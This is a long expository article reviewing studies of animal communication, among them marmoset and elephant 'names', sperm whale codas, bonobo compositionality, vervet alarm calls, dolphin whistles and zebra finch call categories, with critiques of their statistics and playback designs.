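The team checked for confounds like the one in the two-monkey example. When they trained and tested on one caller at a time, accuracy on context rose to an average of 75%, so differences between voices can't explain the result. Because a full mouth could change the sound, they also repeated the test using only feeding quarrels in which the caller had no food in its mouth, and accuracy was 64%. For addressees, they looked at one caller in one context at a time and did better than chance in 12 of 14 cases.

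Prat and colleagues tested their program on one call at a time and trained it on all the others, which could include calls made a few seconds earlier in the same quarrel. Those calls share the caller's mood, position and opponent, so the program could identify the addressee by matching a call to its quarrel. This weakness is called leakage, in which the training data gives away answers to the test. They showed that recordings without calls could not reproduce their results, which makes background noise an unlikely explanation, but calls within a quarrel could still be alike.

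Leakage also makes the permutation test too easy to pass. If a bat has ten quarrels with each of three neighbours and calls ten times in each, there are 300 calls but only 30 independent quarrels. Shuffling the labels call by call treats all 300 calls as independent. Holding out and shuffling whole days would be a better test, and 75 days of recordings should be enough for it. The result for context beats chance by a wide margin and may well hold up, but the margins for addressee and outcome are much smaller.

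### Whom a marmoset is calling

Marmosets are small monkeys that exchange long, high-pitched "phee" calls when they can't see each other. In *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*, Oren, Shapira and colleagues (2024) let pairs of marmosets see each other, then put a screen between them and recorded the calls that followed. The ten monkeys, from three family groups, produced 53,993 calls.

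The researchers described each call by 80 numbers that trace how its pitch and loudness change. For each caller, they trained 100 random forests (classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees) to identify the receiver, the monkey behind the screen. Each forest used 100 calls per receiver, so no receiver was favored for being more common. Because each forest handled only one caller, differences between callers' voices couldn't help it identify the receiver.

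The average area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.798. The AUC is the probability that, for a particular receiver, the classifier scores a randomly chosen call made to that receiver higher than one made to another. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The best result was 0.939, for a monkey called Adonis.

Oren and colleagues also checked for leakage more thoroughly than the bat study did. They retrained the classifiers with one session left out and tested them on that session. Accuracy did not differ significantly, so the classifiers were not just recognising the day of the recording.

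They may still have detected something other than a label. A monkey may be calmer with its mate than with a stranger, which would change its calls in the same way in every session. It may also make its calls more like its partner's, as people's accents drift towards those of the people they talk to, which biologists call vocal accommodation. Accuracy fell early in each session, at around the twentieth call, and then rose steadily. Oren and colleagues suggest that the monkeys became surer who was behind the screen, or increasingly directed their calls at that monkey. Accommodation would also produce a gradual rise, though it wouldn't explain why accuracy was higher at the start.

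Kelly Jaakkola, who studies dolphin cognition, published a critique of the claim in 2025. Oren and Omer (2025) replied under the same title as the original paper, *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*. They maintain that the labels are arbitrary and socially learned, and that accommodation does not explain them. A good test would be to analyse only the calls a monkey makes before its partner has called at all.

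The team also played calls to three of the monkeys. All three were more likely to answer calls that another monkey had directed at them than calls directed at a different monkey. This is better evidence than any classifier score that the difference matters to marmosets, though three animals is a very small sample.

### Identifying whales from their codas

Recordings from a single place can show how much a classifier's score depends on the day of recording. Quintanilha, Virnelli and Zhang (2026), in *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*, used 1,383 codas from the Dominica recordings. They trained one network on the gaps between clicks and another on a spectrogram of the whole coda, then merged the two outputs into one embedding. Training moved the embeddings of codas from the same social unit closer together and pushed others apart. A simple classifier then used the embeddings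 to identify the caller. Only 754 codas, from 11 whales, had a usable caller label.

The score was macro-F1. For each whale,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of codas attributed to the whale that it really made, and *R* is the share of its codas that the program found. Macro-F1 is the average over whales, so a whale with few codas counts as much as one with many. Random guessing among 11 whales would score about 0.09 at most.

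Quintanilha and colleagues split the codas into training and test sets in two ways, either at random or so that no recording date appeared in both sets. The table shows the scores for identifying individuals, including those of pretrained models they tested for comparison.

| Input or model | Random division | Separate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between clicks | 0.439 | 0.379 |
| Simple summary of the frequencies | 0.429 | 0.130 |
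| Both of these together | 0.724 | 0.255 |
| Two-channel encoder | 0.597 | 0.248 |
| AVES | 0.491 | 0.074 |
| BirdNET | 0.480 | 0.085 |
| WhAM | 0.450 | 0.101 |

The encoder did worse than a simple combination of timing and frequencies on the random division, so its design brought no clear benefit. Between the columns, the score for timing fell only slightly, while the scores based on sound alone fell to near the level of guessing. Sound seems to have helped mainly by identifying the recording day or equipment. The original files had four sampling rates, which suggests that the equipment changed.

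Each test with separate dates could score only three to six whales, and the results varied a great deal, so the paper warns against attributing the whole drop to recording conditions. But it would be equally unwise to treat the scores from random splits as a measure of how recognisable a whale's voice is.

Recording dates can also inflate scores for social unit. Unit F produced 358 of the 368 codas recorded in 2005, so a program that recognised that year's recordings could label them all "F" and be right 97% of the time. AVES scored 0.910 for social unit when codas were divided randomly between training and testing, and 0.700 when the two sets came from different dates. The WhAM paper's high scores for social unit came from the same collection of recordings, and may be partly due to recording dates if its training and test sets also shared dates.

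The accuracy of identifying a caller also depends on the set of candidates. Quintanilha and colleagues cite earlier work by Gero, Whitehead and Rendell in which the timing of 5R1 codas identified individuals with 73% to 83% accuracy within a social unit, but only 46% when the units were pooled. The timing of 1+1+3 codas didn't reliably distinguish individuals within a unit.

### Do elephants have names?

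Dolphins and some parrots address each other by copying a call that the other animal uses to identify itself, whereas human names don't imitate a sound the named person makes. In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) asked whether elephants also use labels that aren't imitations.

The researchers analysed 469 rumbles, the low-frequency calls that elephants use in most situations, from two areas of Kenya. The recordings were made between 1986 and 2022 and include 101 callers and 117 receivers. An elephant might rumble to reach a distant companion, greet one nearby or comfort a calf. For a distant call, they took the receiver to be the only adult in the family who was separated from the caller, or the only elephant that responded. They left out calls whose receiver was uncertain.

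A random forest identified the receiver correctly for 27.5% of the 437 calls with a known caller, compared with 8.0% when the team shuffled the acoustic measurements. The chance level is higher than 1 in 117 because some elephants received far more calls than others, so guessing those elephants more often improves accuracy.

This result alone is weak evidence for names. The test calls came from the same pairs of elephants as the training calls, and half of the callers addressed at most two receivers in the data. If a caller addressed two receivers equally often, a program could recognise the caller's voice, guess between the two, and be right half the time. Shuffling the measurements destroys information about both the caller and the receiver, so the comparison with 8.0% can't show which information the program used.

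Pardo and colleagues recognised this problem and compared pairs of calls from the same elephant. Two calls to the same receiver were more alike than calls to two different receivers with the same kind of relationship to the caller, such as two of her calves. The difference remained after they controlled for context and for whether the calls were made on the same day. It was statistically clear (*P* = 0.0003) but small, accounting for about 6% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

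The measure of similarity could also make calls to the same receiver look more alike than they are. Two calls counted as similar if a random forest often sorted them into the same final group, and the researchers had trained that forest on these same calls to tell receivers apart. Shuffling the receivers among each elephant's calls and retraining the forest would show how large the effect is.

### One name or many?

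If elephants have names in the human sense, different callers should use the same name for the same elephant. The evidence for this is mixed. Calls from different elephants to the same receiver were slightly more alike than calls to different receivers, but this accounted for only 0.4% of the remaining variation, and the finding relied on the same measure of similarity. When tested on pairs of callers and receivers absent from its training, the forest identified the receiver for 1.1% of calls, compared with 1.4% for shuffled data.

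That failure doesn't rule out shared names, because the test was extremely hard. At least half of the receivers had only one caller in the data, so holding out that pair left the random forest with no calls to that receiver to learn from. Recognising the caller's voice would also mislead it towards the other elephants she had addressed in the training data. A fairer test would need many calls to each receiver from several callers.

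The results on imitation are clearer. The researchers separated calls that sounded more like the receiver than the caller's calls usually did from calls that sounded less like her. The random forest identified the receiver more often than chance in both groups, with 20.1% correct against 7.7% by chance in the first and 32.6% against 17.9% in the second. If elephants were simply copying the receiver's voice, it should have done no better than chance on the second group. Calls were slightly more similar to the receiver's own when addressed to her, but the difference wasn't significant (*P* = 0.056), and Pardo and colleagues say only that the elephants "probably" don't rely on imitation.

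The forest's success also depended on the situation. Among calls that it classified consistently, it was right for 42% of long-distance calls and 47% of calls to calves, but only 4% of greetings. The gap between long-distance calls and greetings makes sense, because an elephant has more use for a name when the elephant it is calling is out of sight. The high score for calls to calves is more surprising, since the calf is standing next to the caller.

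### Playing the calls back

The strongest evidence comes from the elephants' own responses. The team played recorded rumbles to 17 elephants. Each elephant usually heard one call that had been addressed to it and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant. The team waited at least a week between playbacks to the same animal, and the people scoring the responses didn't know which call was which. Most of the recordings were used as the addressed call for one elephant and as the control for another, so the results can't be due to some calls simply being more exciting than others.

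An elephant that had not yet approached the loudspeaker was an estimated 8.8 times as likely to do so at any given moment after a call addressed to her as after the control. She also called back sooner and called 2.4 times as often. One elephant called eight times and approached after the call addressed to her, but called only once and stayed away after the control. Only one elephant clearly responded more strongly to the control. How soon the elephants became vigilant, and for how long, did not differ significantly between the two.

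The general direction of the results is more certain than the exact figures. The model of approach times used only 34 playbacks to estimate the effects of ten quantities, including distance, loudness and the relationship between the caller and the original receiver. Estimating so many effects from so little data can produce large and unstable estimates. Repeating the experiment with another 20 or 30 elephants would tell us more than further analysis of these 17. The data are public, but no independent reanalysis appears to have been published.

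In Science Media Centre Spain's *African elephants address each other with name-like calls, study finds* (2024), Kurt Hammerschmidt, who studies vocal communication at the German Primate Centre, said he saw no evidence of names. He argued that names are clearly distinct from each other and that the study found no such categories. He also wanted accuracy at least four to ten times above chance, and said that only three of the 17 elephants had clearly called more in response to calls addressed to them.

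Hammerschmidt's first point is a good one, because nobody has isolated the part of a rumble that would be the name. Pardo and colleagues suspect that it is a subtle combination of many features, mixed with information about age, mood and identity. His demand for a multiple of chance is less reasonable, because a classifier with two options can never do better than twice chance. His example, a study that identified macaque-style "coo" calls from 67 adult females with 68.5% accuracy, concerned callers, who are easier to identify than receivers because their voices differ. He also thinks the results show imperfect imitation, but the random forest did well on calls that sounded less like the receiver.

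Robert Barton, an evolutionary biologist at Durham University, accepted that the similarity between callers was interesting but called the talk of names "fanciful". Elephants could learn to associate a certain sound with a certain companion without the sound standing for her. The playback experiment can't distinguish between these views, since an elephant would come to the loudspeaker either way. Yossi Yovel, from the bat study, also thought there could be other explanations, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *African elephants may call each other by name*.

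In July 2026, Jaakkola and colleagues proposed three minimum criteria for a name, as Live Science's *Do other animals call each other by name?* reports. The call must refer to one individual and stand for that individual in the user's mind, and at least two animals must share it. Jaakkola considers the evidence strongest for bottlenose dolphins and thinks elephants, parrots and marmosets need more research. The elephant study's evidence is strongest for the first criterion and weak for the third. *Name use by companion parrots* concludes that nobody has yet found unequivocal use of names among wild animals.

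### Bonobo calls in a space of contexts

A classifier can choose only from contexts listed beforehand. For *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) instead noted as much as they could about each call and looked for patterns afterwards. They used 700 recordings of wild bonobos and over 300 features of context, according to *Bonobo communication shares compositional similarities with human language* (2025).

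The method used to analyse the bonobo calls comes from distributional semantics, which estimates how close two words are in meaning from how similar their contexts are. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so they get similar positions. For the bonobos, features of the situation replaced neighbouring words. Each type of call then has a position in a space of contexts, like an embedding based on situations instead of sound.

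The team wanted to know whether bonobos combine calls compositionally, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are combined. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. In the trivial kind, the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is blond and is a dancer. "Bad dancer" is an example of the nontrivial kind, because "bad" changes how we understand "dancer" and the phrase doesn't mean a bad person who dances. Recent studies had suggested that animals lack nontrivial compositionality.

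Two invented features are enough to show the logic. Suppose call A occurs while the group is resting on 20% of occasions and while it is travelling on 80%, and call B on 60% and 20%. If the meanings simply add up, the contexts of the combination AB should be a mixture of the two, perhaps around 40% and 50%. The distance between this prediction *u* and the observed position *v* is

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

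If 90% of AB's occurrences are during rest and none are during travel, the distance is about 0.71, which is large on this scale. One call seems to have changed what the other contributes.

In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet and colleagues applied a multi-step procedure that linguists had used on human communication. They found four compositional combinations of calls, three of them nontrivial, and every call type in the repertoire occurs in at least one compositional combination.

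But a large distance can also mean that AB is an idiom. The contexts of "red herring" can't be predicted from those of "red" and "herring" because the phrase has a meaning of its own. Linguists can tell a modifier from part of an idiom because a modifier has the same effect on different words, as "bad" does in "bad cook" and "bad driver". The equivalent for bonobos would be a call that shifts the contexts of several other calls in the same direction, but with only three combinations, there are few chances to find one.

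Similar contexts also don't guarantee similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, and an alarm call and an all-clear might occur in much the same situations. The sample matters too, because the 700 recordings have to cover every call and combination. If a rare combination came mostly from a few bonobos, its position would partly reflect those bonobos' habits, just as the food calls in the earlier example partly reflected monkey A.

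Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* reports that one sceptic would be impressed if the method used to find compositionality in bonobo calls failed to find it in bacteria. This is a sensible request for a negative control, because a positive result for bonobos is hard to interpret unless the method gives a negative result for some system that lacks compositionality. Simon Townsend replied that nontrivial compositionality might be more widespread than people had assumed, though he doubted that it would be extensive outside primates.

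He and Martin Surbeck go further in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, suggesting that the ancestors of humans and bonobos already used compositionality at least 7 million years ago. That depends on both species having inherited it from a common ancestor, and on the bonobo result holding up. The researchers rightly regard their method as far more efficient than playing recordings to the animals, but it only describes when bonobos call, not what other bonobos understand.

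### Information that nobody may be using

The close calls that meerkats make while foraging differ between groups, so an analyst can work out the group from the sound, but meerkats fail to discriminate between the calls of different groups. *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups* mentions this result because something similar may be true of elephants. A random forest detected differences between the rumbles of different social groups, but its accuracy was so low that elephants probably can't use the differences to tell which group a caller belongs to. The differences may be a by-product of vocal learning that evolved for another purpose.

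An animal may also use one kind of call and ignore another that looks just as informative to us. In *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, Lahiff, Clay and colleagues (2025) found that alarm calls evoked mental representations in a bonobo, while food calls did not. They tested only one animal, so the result may not hold for other bonobos.

A classifier can also miss information that the animals use. Prat and colleagues ignored the timing of sounds within a call, and bats may get information from it. When a classifier fails, it shows only that those measurements, with that amount of data, were not enough to make the prediction.

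It is also unclear whether bats use the information that the program did find. The bat study suggested that an eavesdropping bat could in theory tell whom another bat was addressing, but eight years later Pardo and colleagues noted that it was still unknown whether bats perceive this information.

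## Testing meaning on the animals themselves

Researchers can test whether an animal uses the information in a call by playing it the call and watching what it does. The elephant team did this with rumbles, but nobody has yet done it with the "vowels" in sperm whale codas. Researchers can also train animals to sort calls for a reward. These experiments have changed what biologists can claim about monkeys, tits, dolphins and finches, although a response often fits several possible meanings of the call.

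### Separating a call from its cause

Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call and the rest of its group climbs a tree. The call may have sent them up, but they may also have seen the leopard, or seen the caller run. Recording more episodes won't separate these explanations, because the call and the leopard keep arriving together. A researcher with a hidden loudspeaker can choose a moment when no leopard is near, much as computer scientists swap the messages that artificial agents send each other. If she decides at random whether to play the call or a control sound, the effect of the call is

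$$P(\text{climb}\mid\text{call played})-P(\text{climb}\mid\text{control played})$$

The leopard can't contribute to this difference because it is absent in both cases.

Researchers designing the experiment first have to find clear recordings and decide whose calls to use, since an animal may respond differently to a mate, a neighbour and a stranger.

The control in a playback experiment should match the call in everything except the property the researcher wants to test. If she compares an alarm call with silence, a difference in the animals' response may show only that they noticed the loudspeaker. A difference between their responses to an alarm call and to background noise may show only that they respond to calls in general. To show that they distinguish alarm calls from other calls, she needs to compare the alarm call with a different natural call of about the same length and loudness.

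Whoever scores the behaviour shouldn't know which sound the animals heard, because a person who expects monkeys to look up may count a slight tilt of the head as looking up. Scoring from silent video prevents this. The researcher should also choose her measure of response in advance. If she measures ten unrelated behaviours and the call affects none of them, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

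Sample size is easy to miscount. Suppose a team plays one alarm call 40 times and one contact call 40 times. The alarm recording might include a snapping twig, or come from an unusually loud monkey. The broadcasts tell the team a lot about those two recordings but little about alarm calls and contact calls in general. Treating such repeats as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. If the average response differs between recordings of the same call type with a standard deviation of *σ<sub>r</sub>*, and responses to one recording vary between trials with a standard deviation of *σ<sub>e</sub>*, the average over *m* recordings and *n* trials has a standard error of

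$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

If *σ<sub>r</sub>* is 2 head turns and *σ<sub>e</sub>* is 4, broadcasting one recording 40 times gives a standard error of 2.1 head turns, and more broadcasts cannot bring it below 2. Playing 40 recordings once each gives a standard error of 0.7. The same problem arises if most of the responses come from one animal, or from one group whose members copy each other.

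### Vervet alarm calls

In the best-known playback experiment, published in *Science* in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya when no predators were present. *The Indexical Voice* quotes their result: leopard alarms made the monkeys run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. Each reaction suited the predator, whereas if the calls conveyed only how frightened the caller was, the reactions should have differed only in strength.

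*Aping Language* says people came to see the calls as word-like labels for predators, partly because the calls don't resemble the predators. A more cautious term is "functional reference", which *Language Evolution* applies to a call if animals reliably produce it in response to a certain kind of thing and it reliably triggers the right reaction. A smoke alarm would qualify, so functional reference doesn't require the sender to have anything in mind. The same paper calls it "clearly mistaken" to treat the calls as something like first words, and notes that they belong to small, innate sets.

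The link between call and predator is also looser than the textbook version. In *Vervets revisited* (2015), Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, including Seyfarth and Cheney, analysed the calls' acoustics and could easily distinguish those given to leopards, eagles and snakes. But vervets also give similar-sounding calls during aggression. *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling* mentions a study of South African vervets that found adults using alarm calls in conflicts within and between groups. A monkey that hears such a call during a fight has good reason to take the fight into account. Playbacks deliberately remove this context, so the 1980 experiment shows that the calls alone can be enough to guide a listener's response, but not how much listeners normally rely on other clues.

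It also doesn't show whether monkeys compare calls by sound or by what they have learned to expect. Researchers can investigate this with a habituation test, in which they play one sound repeatedly until the animal stops responding, then play a different one. If the response returns, the animal has noticed a difference. If it doesn't, the animal may be treating the two sounds as equivalent, or it may be tired or bored. To check for tiredness or boredom, the test should end with a sound that ought to revive the response.

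Cheney and Seyfarth reported such a test in 1988. Vervets make two calls, a "wrr" and a "chutter", when another group is near. The calls sound different, but monkeys that had got used to one individual's wrr also responded less to that individual's chutter. Monkeys that had got used to a leopard alarm did not respond less to an eagle alarm. The monkeys seem to have grouped the calls by situation, though they may have learned only that this particular monkey was unreliable about other groups.

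### Japanese tits and the order of notes

Toshitaka Suzuki used playback to test whether birds combine the meanings of two calls. Japanese tits warn of predators with a call of three notes, A, B and C, and attract other tits with a string of D notes. When they gather to harass a predator, they often give both calls, in the order ABC–D.

In the first experiment of *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser (2016) assembled 21 ABC–D calls from recordings of 17 birds. They cut off one part or the other to make the ABC and D calls, so the three versions came from the same caller and differed only in which notes they included. Each of 21 breeding tits heard its own set of three calls, plus background noise, in random order. Each playback lasted 90 seconds, with at least two hours between trials at the same nest. The researchers counted how often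 each bird turned its head from side to side and noted whether it came within two metres of the loudspeaker.

Birds that hear ABC–D might react to ABC and D separately. In that case the order shouldn't matter, so the second experiment compared ABC–D with an artificial D–ABC. Thirty-four other tits each heard only one of the two. The researchers left at least 1.6 seconds between calls so that the end of one D–ABC and the start of the next wouldn't sound like ABC–D.

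| Sound | Scanning | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | High | Rare |
| D | Low | Common |
| ABC–D | High | Common |
| D–ABC | Lower than for ABC–D | Rare |
| Background noise | Low | None |

The responses to ABC and D fit how the birds use these calls. In 187 observed nest visits, parents gave D calls more often when they arrived alone, and their mates were more likely to join them if they called. Suzuki and his colleagues conclude that tits have compositional syntax, which bonobos may also have.

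The results do rule out the possibility that tits react to each part separately, because they would then have scanned and approached after D–ABC as well. But a tit could have learned ABC–D as a single signal for harassing a predator, in which case a weak response to the unfamiliar D–ABC would be unsurprising. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reviews this alternative, and *Meaningful syntactic structure in songbird vocalizations?* also questions the original conclusion. The second paper points out that tits produced 175 different note combinations in just two contexts, so an experiment on one combination covers little of the system.

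Suzuki's team replied in *Call combinations in birds and the evolution of compositional syntax* that tits keep scanning as they approach, rather than scanning first and approaching afterwards. They also describe an experiment in which they replaced the D notes with the recruitment call of the willow tit, a related species that joins the same flocks. Tits responded to the new combination much as they did to ABC–D, but responded less when its order was reversed. This is better evidence than the original reversal, because the birds can't have learned an artificial mixture of two species' calls as a single signal.

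One weakness of the 2016 study, which would be easy to fix, is that observers could presumably hear the playback while they counted the birds' responses. They spoke their counts into a recorder from 10 to 15 metres away, and the paper doesn't mention blind scoring. Few people would mistake whether a bird came to the loudspeaker, but expectation could more easily bias a count of rapid head turns.

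### Dolphins that answer to their own whistle

Researchers have played signature whistles to dolphins for decades. In *Signature whistle shape conveys identity information to bottlenose dolphins* (2006), Janik, Sayigh and Wells used synthetic whistles that kept the rise and fall in pitch but removed the whistler's voice. Dolphins still turned towards the loudspeaker more often for the whistles of close relatives than for those of other dolphins they knew. *What's in a voice?* reports no such difference when researchers played other types of whistle, which contain the voice but no individual pattern. So dolphins seem to recognise each other by the pattern rather than the voice. *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin* cautions that turning towards more familiar whistles doesn't prove that a dolphin knows who made them.

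Playback experiments provide part of the evidence that dolphins address each other by copying signature whistles. King and Janik (2013), in *Bottlenose dolphins can use learned vocal labels to address each other*, followed wild groups off the east coast of Scotland until they recognised a signature whistle. In ten trials they played the group a synthetic copy made on the boat, and in two they played the natural recording. Other groups heard either the signature whistle of a captive dolphin from Germany or Florida, or a local whistle that would have been familiar. Each group heard only one playback. Five people who didn't know the context then rated how closely the dolphins' whistles over the next minute matched the playback.

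At least one dolphin answered with the same whistle in eight of the 12 groups that heard a copy, two of the 12 that heard a familiar control, and none of the ten that heard an unfamiliar one. The samples are small, but the difference between the copy and familiar groups is probably not luck. Ten of these 24 groups answered with the same whistle, and if the type of playback made no difference, eight or more of the ten would be copy groups only about 2% of the time.

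The researchers couldn't see which dolphin answered, so the reply could have come from the whistle's owner or from a companion copying it. They favour the owner because earlier studies found only about 0.2 copies per minute after a whistle, while this study recorded 22 matching whistles in 12 minutes, or 1.8 per minute.

But the controls don't fully rule out coincidence. Dolphins produce their own signature whistles all the time, and in the copy trials the whistle's owner was in the group, so it could have matched the playback by chance. In 18 of the 22 control trials, the owner was outside the group and couldn't have done so. The familiar control whistles also weren't confirmed to be signature whistles. Coincidence is unlikely, though, because no dolphin produced the matching whistle in the minute before any of the eight successful playbacks, and the first match came after an average of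 3.8 seconds. King and Janik also say that the dolphins didn't all respond with their own whistles whenever they heard a companion's. It would still be useful to play two group members' whistles on separate occasions and use several hydrophones to locate which dolphin answers.

If the owner did answer, dolphins can be addressed by a learned label. King and Janik acknowledge that dolphins might simply learn that a certain whistle makes a certain companion approach. They think it more likely that the caller has that companion in mind, because captive dolphins can learn invented signals for objects and use them to report whether the object is there. Their playbacks tested only how a dolphin responds to hearing its own whistle, and so provide no direct evidence about the caller that copies it.

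### Whistles that many dolphins share

While testing whether dolphins recognise voices, Laela Sayigh and her colleagues noticed that different dolphins in Sarasota, Florida, made the same non-signature whistles. They had recorded known animals with suction-cup hydrophones, so they could tell which dolphin made each whistle. Their 2025 preprint, *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, reports 22 shared types in a community of 170 dolphins. At least 25 dolphins made the type called NSWA, and at least 35 made NSWB.

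In the playbacks, which the team films with drones, most dolphins that heard NSWA responded negatively. Sayigh wrote for WLRN (2026) that one of the shared whistles often makes dolphins swim away, which suggests an alarm. Most dolphins that heard their own signature whistle responded positively, so they don't avoid every whistle from the loudspeaker. But a signature whistle is a poor match for NSWA because it is special to the listener. How loud the playback was at the dolphin's location also had a significant effect on how strongly it responded. Playing other shared whistles at the same loudness would show whether dolphins respond differently to NSWA.

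The interpretation of NSWB is weaker. Dolphins responded to it in varied ways, and the researchers suggest that it is a "query" made when a dolphin hears something unexpected. Varied responses would also fit a whistle with no consistent function, or one whose function depends on something the researchers haven't noticed. In an earlier abstract with the same title, Sayigh, Janik and colleagues (2024) predict that if NSWB is a query, males should be more inclined to explore its source than females with calves. Testing this could help distinguish between these explanations. They also report that in two trials the dolphin hearing the playback produced NSWB itself.

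The preprint suggests that because signature whistles are learned and appear to refer to individuals, the shared whistles are probably learned and referential too. But a species can have both learned and unlearned signals, just as people have words and screams. Sayigh told National Geographic only that the whistles could function like words, and she told her employer, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, that her team needs a lot more data from dolphins of different ages and sexes doing different things.

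### Zebra finches sort their own calls

A playback tests how animals react to a few calls, whereas a sorting task can test a whole repertoire. Beckwith explains in *Zebra finches categorize their vocal calls by meaning* that biologists usually define call types by how they sound, when animals use them and how others respond. A sorting task can show whether the birds group the calls into the same types.

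Julie Elie spent years watching zebra finches in Australia and in the laboratory. She noted how the calling bird and the birds that heard it behaved with each call, and sorted the calls into 11 types, including calls for alarm, distress, hunger, aggression and keeping in contact. Earlier brain recordings had supported her list. In *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, the activity of groups of neurons matched the 11 types better than it matched 11 groups based only on sound. The paper left open how the birds themselves would sort the calls.

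Elie and Frédéric Theunissen already had a suitable task. In *Zebra finches identify individuals using vocal signatures unique to each call type*, they trained 13 adult finches to peck a pad that played short series of calls from one of two unfamiliar birds. One bird's calls played only 20% of the time, and a finch that heard them through got seeds. It could also peck again to skip to the next series. Each series lasted about six seconds, so a finch that never skipped would wait 30 seconds on average for each reward, while one that skipped every unrewarded series after a second would wait only ten. This gives the finch a reason to skip unrewarded calls when it can recognize them, so its skipping shows which calls it can tell apart.

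In the later study, published in *Science* in September 2025, the researchers tied the reward to a type of call instead of a caller. According to Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley, the finches heard several hundred calls in random order, drawn from about 8,000 calls by more than 30 birds. Only one call type brought seeds on any given day, the Jeremy Coller Foundation reports, and the birds quickly learned which. With so many callers and recordings, they could hardly have memorised individual sounds, so they had to treat calls from many birds as the same type.

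This supports Elie's categories but doesn't prove that finches would have divided the repertoire the same way without training. Animals can learn distinctions that play no part in their lives. Pigeons, for example, have learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. Researchers could test this by rewarding arbitrary mixtures, such as half the alarm calls and half the hunger calls. If the 11 types are natural categories for finches, the birds should learn them much faster than the mixtures.

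The birds' mistakes are more revealing because nobody rewarded the birds for making them. Finches sometimes confused the soft "tet" call, which they use when close together, with the loud call they use when they can't see each other. The two sound quite different, but both keep birds in contact. The birds seldom confused the tet with the "thuk", an alarm call that sounds much like it. In general, shared meaning led to more mistakes than similar sound did.

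The logic of the analysis can be written as

$$\text{confusion}_{ij}=a+b\,(\text{similarity in sound})_{ij}+c\,(\text{similarity in meaning})_{ij}$$

for each pair of call types *i* and *j*. If finches went only by sound, *c* would be zero once the similarity in sound was accounted for.

The contact calls are a much better example of birds confusing calls because of their meaning than aggressive and distress calls are. Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches' vocabulary* says that birds mix up aggressive and distress calls because their meanings are related. But it also says that Elie's program, which had only the sound to go on, had trouble telling them apart, so the birds may have confused them because they sound similar.

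"Similar in sound" also has to mean similar as finches hear it. If finches pay attention to features that the researchers didn't measure, two calls that look far apart in the analysis might sound alike to the birds. Testing how well finches can tell apart artificial versions of the calls that have no natural use would directly measure what sounds similar to them.

Another possible explanation, a reflex, doesn't fit the results well. If alarm calls made finches freeze, the birds wouldn't peck to skip them, so on days when tet calls brought seeds, they would appear to mistake alarms for tets more often. But the birds seldom confused the two calls.

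The errors show that finches group calls partly by something other than sound, and that these groups resemble the ones Elie drew up from behaviour. This makes her list far better supported than one based on clustering alone. Theunissen's claim that the team showed "indirectly" that birds understand what they are saying is closer to the evidence than Elie's view that the errors prove finches have a mental representation of what calls mean. The foundation goes further and writes of "mental imagery", but a finch could confuse two contact calls because both make it want to call back, without picturing anything.

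### Twenty minutes with a humpback whale

In an interactive playback, researchers adjust the broadcast to what the animal does, whereas in most playbacks they decide beforehand when to broadcast each sound. Brenda McCowan and Laurance Doyle, who had applied Zipf's law to dolphin whistles, tried interactive playback with colleagues in Southeast Alaska in August 2021.

*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes a playback experiment with a humpback whale. The researchers recorded a "whup", which biologists think humpbacks use to make contact, from a loose gathering of nine whales. The next day they played it near one of the nine, an adult female called Twain. She began to call after the third broadcast, and from then on they timed the broadcasts to fit her calls. In 20 minutes they played the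 whup 38 times and recorded 36 whups from Twain, who stayed within about 100 metres of the boat. They recorded none in the 20 minutes before or the 20 minutes after.

Observers on the upper deck, who didn't know what was playing, noted how Twain moved and breathed. The researchers used these notes to divide the encounter into three phases: engagement, agitation and disengagement. The agitation phase included three wheezy or forceful breaths, which biologists associate with excitement or agitation in humpbacks. Twain then turned away from the boat and left.

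The researchers call this an "intentional human-whale acoustic (and behavioral) interaction". They base this mainly on the intervals between calls. Twain was 9.9 times as likely to match the interval of the previous broadcast in the engagement phase as in the agitation phase. The criterion was loose enough that intervals of 10 and 14 seconds would count as a match.

A larger problem is that people controlled half of the exchange. The experimenters were paying attention to Twain's calls, so if both sides called about every ten seconds, their intervals would match even if she was ignoring the broadcasts. To test this, the experimenters could have replayed the timing of an earlier session, so that the broadcasts no longer depended on her calls. If she had matched the intervals only when the broadcasts responded to her, that would be evidence that the exchange mattered to her.

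Turn-taking can also be very simple. The paper mentions alternating signals in grasshoppers, cicadas and fireflies. A whale that answers each whup it hears would produce a regular exchange without intending a conversation, and we would expect it to answer if the whup is a contact call.

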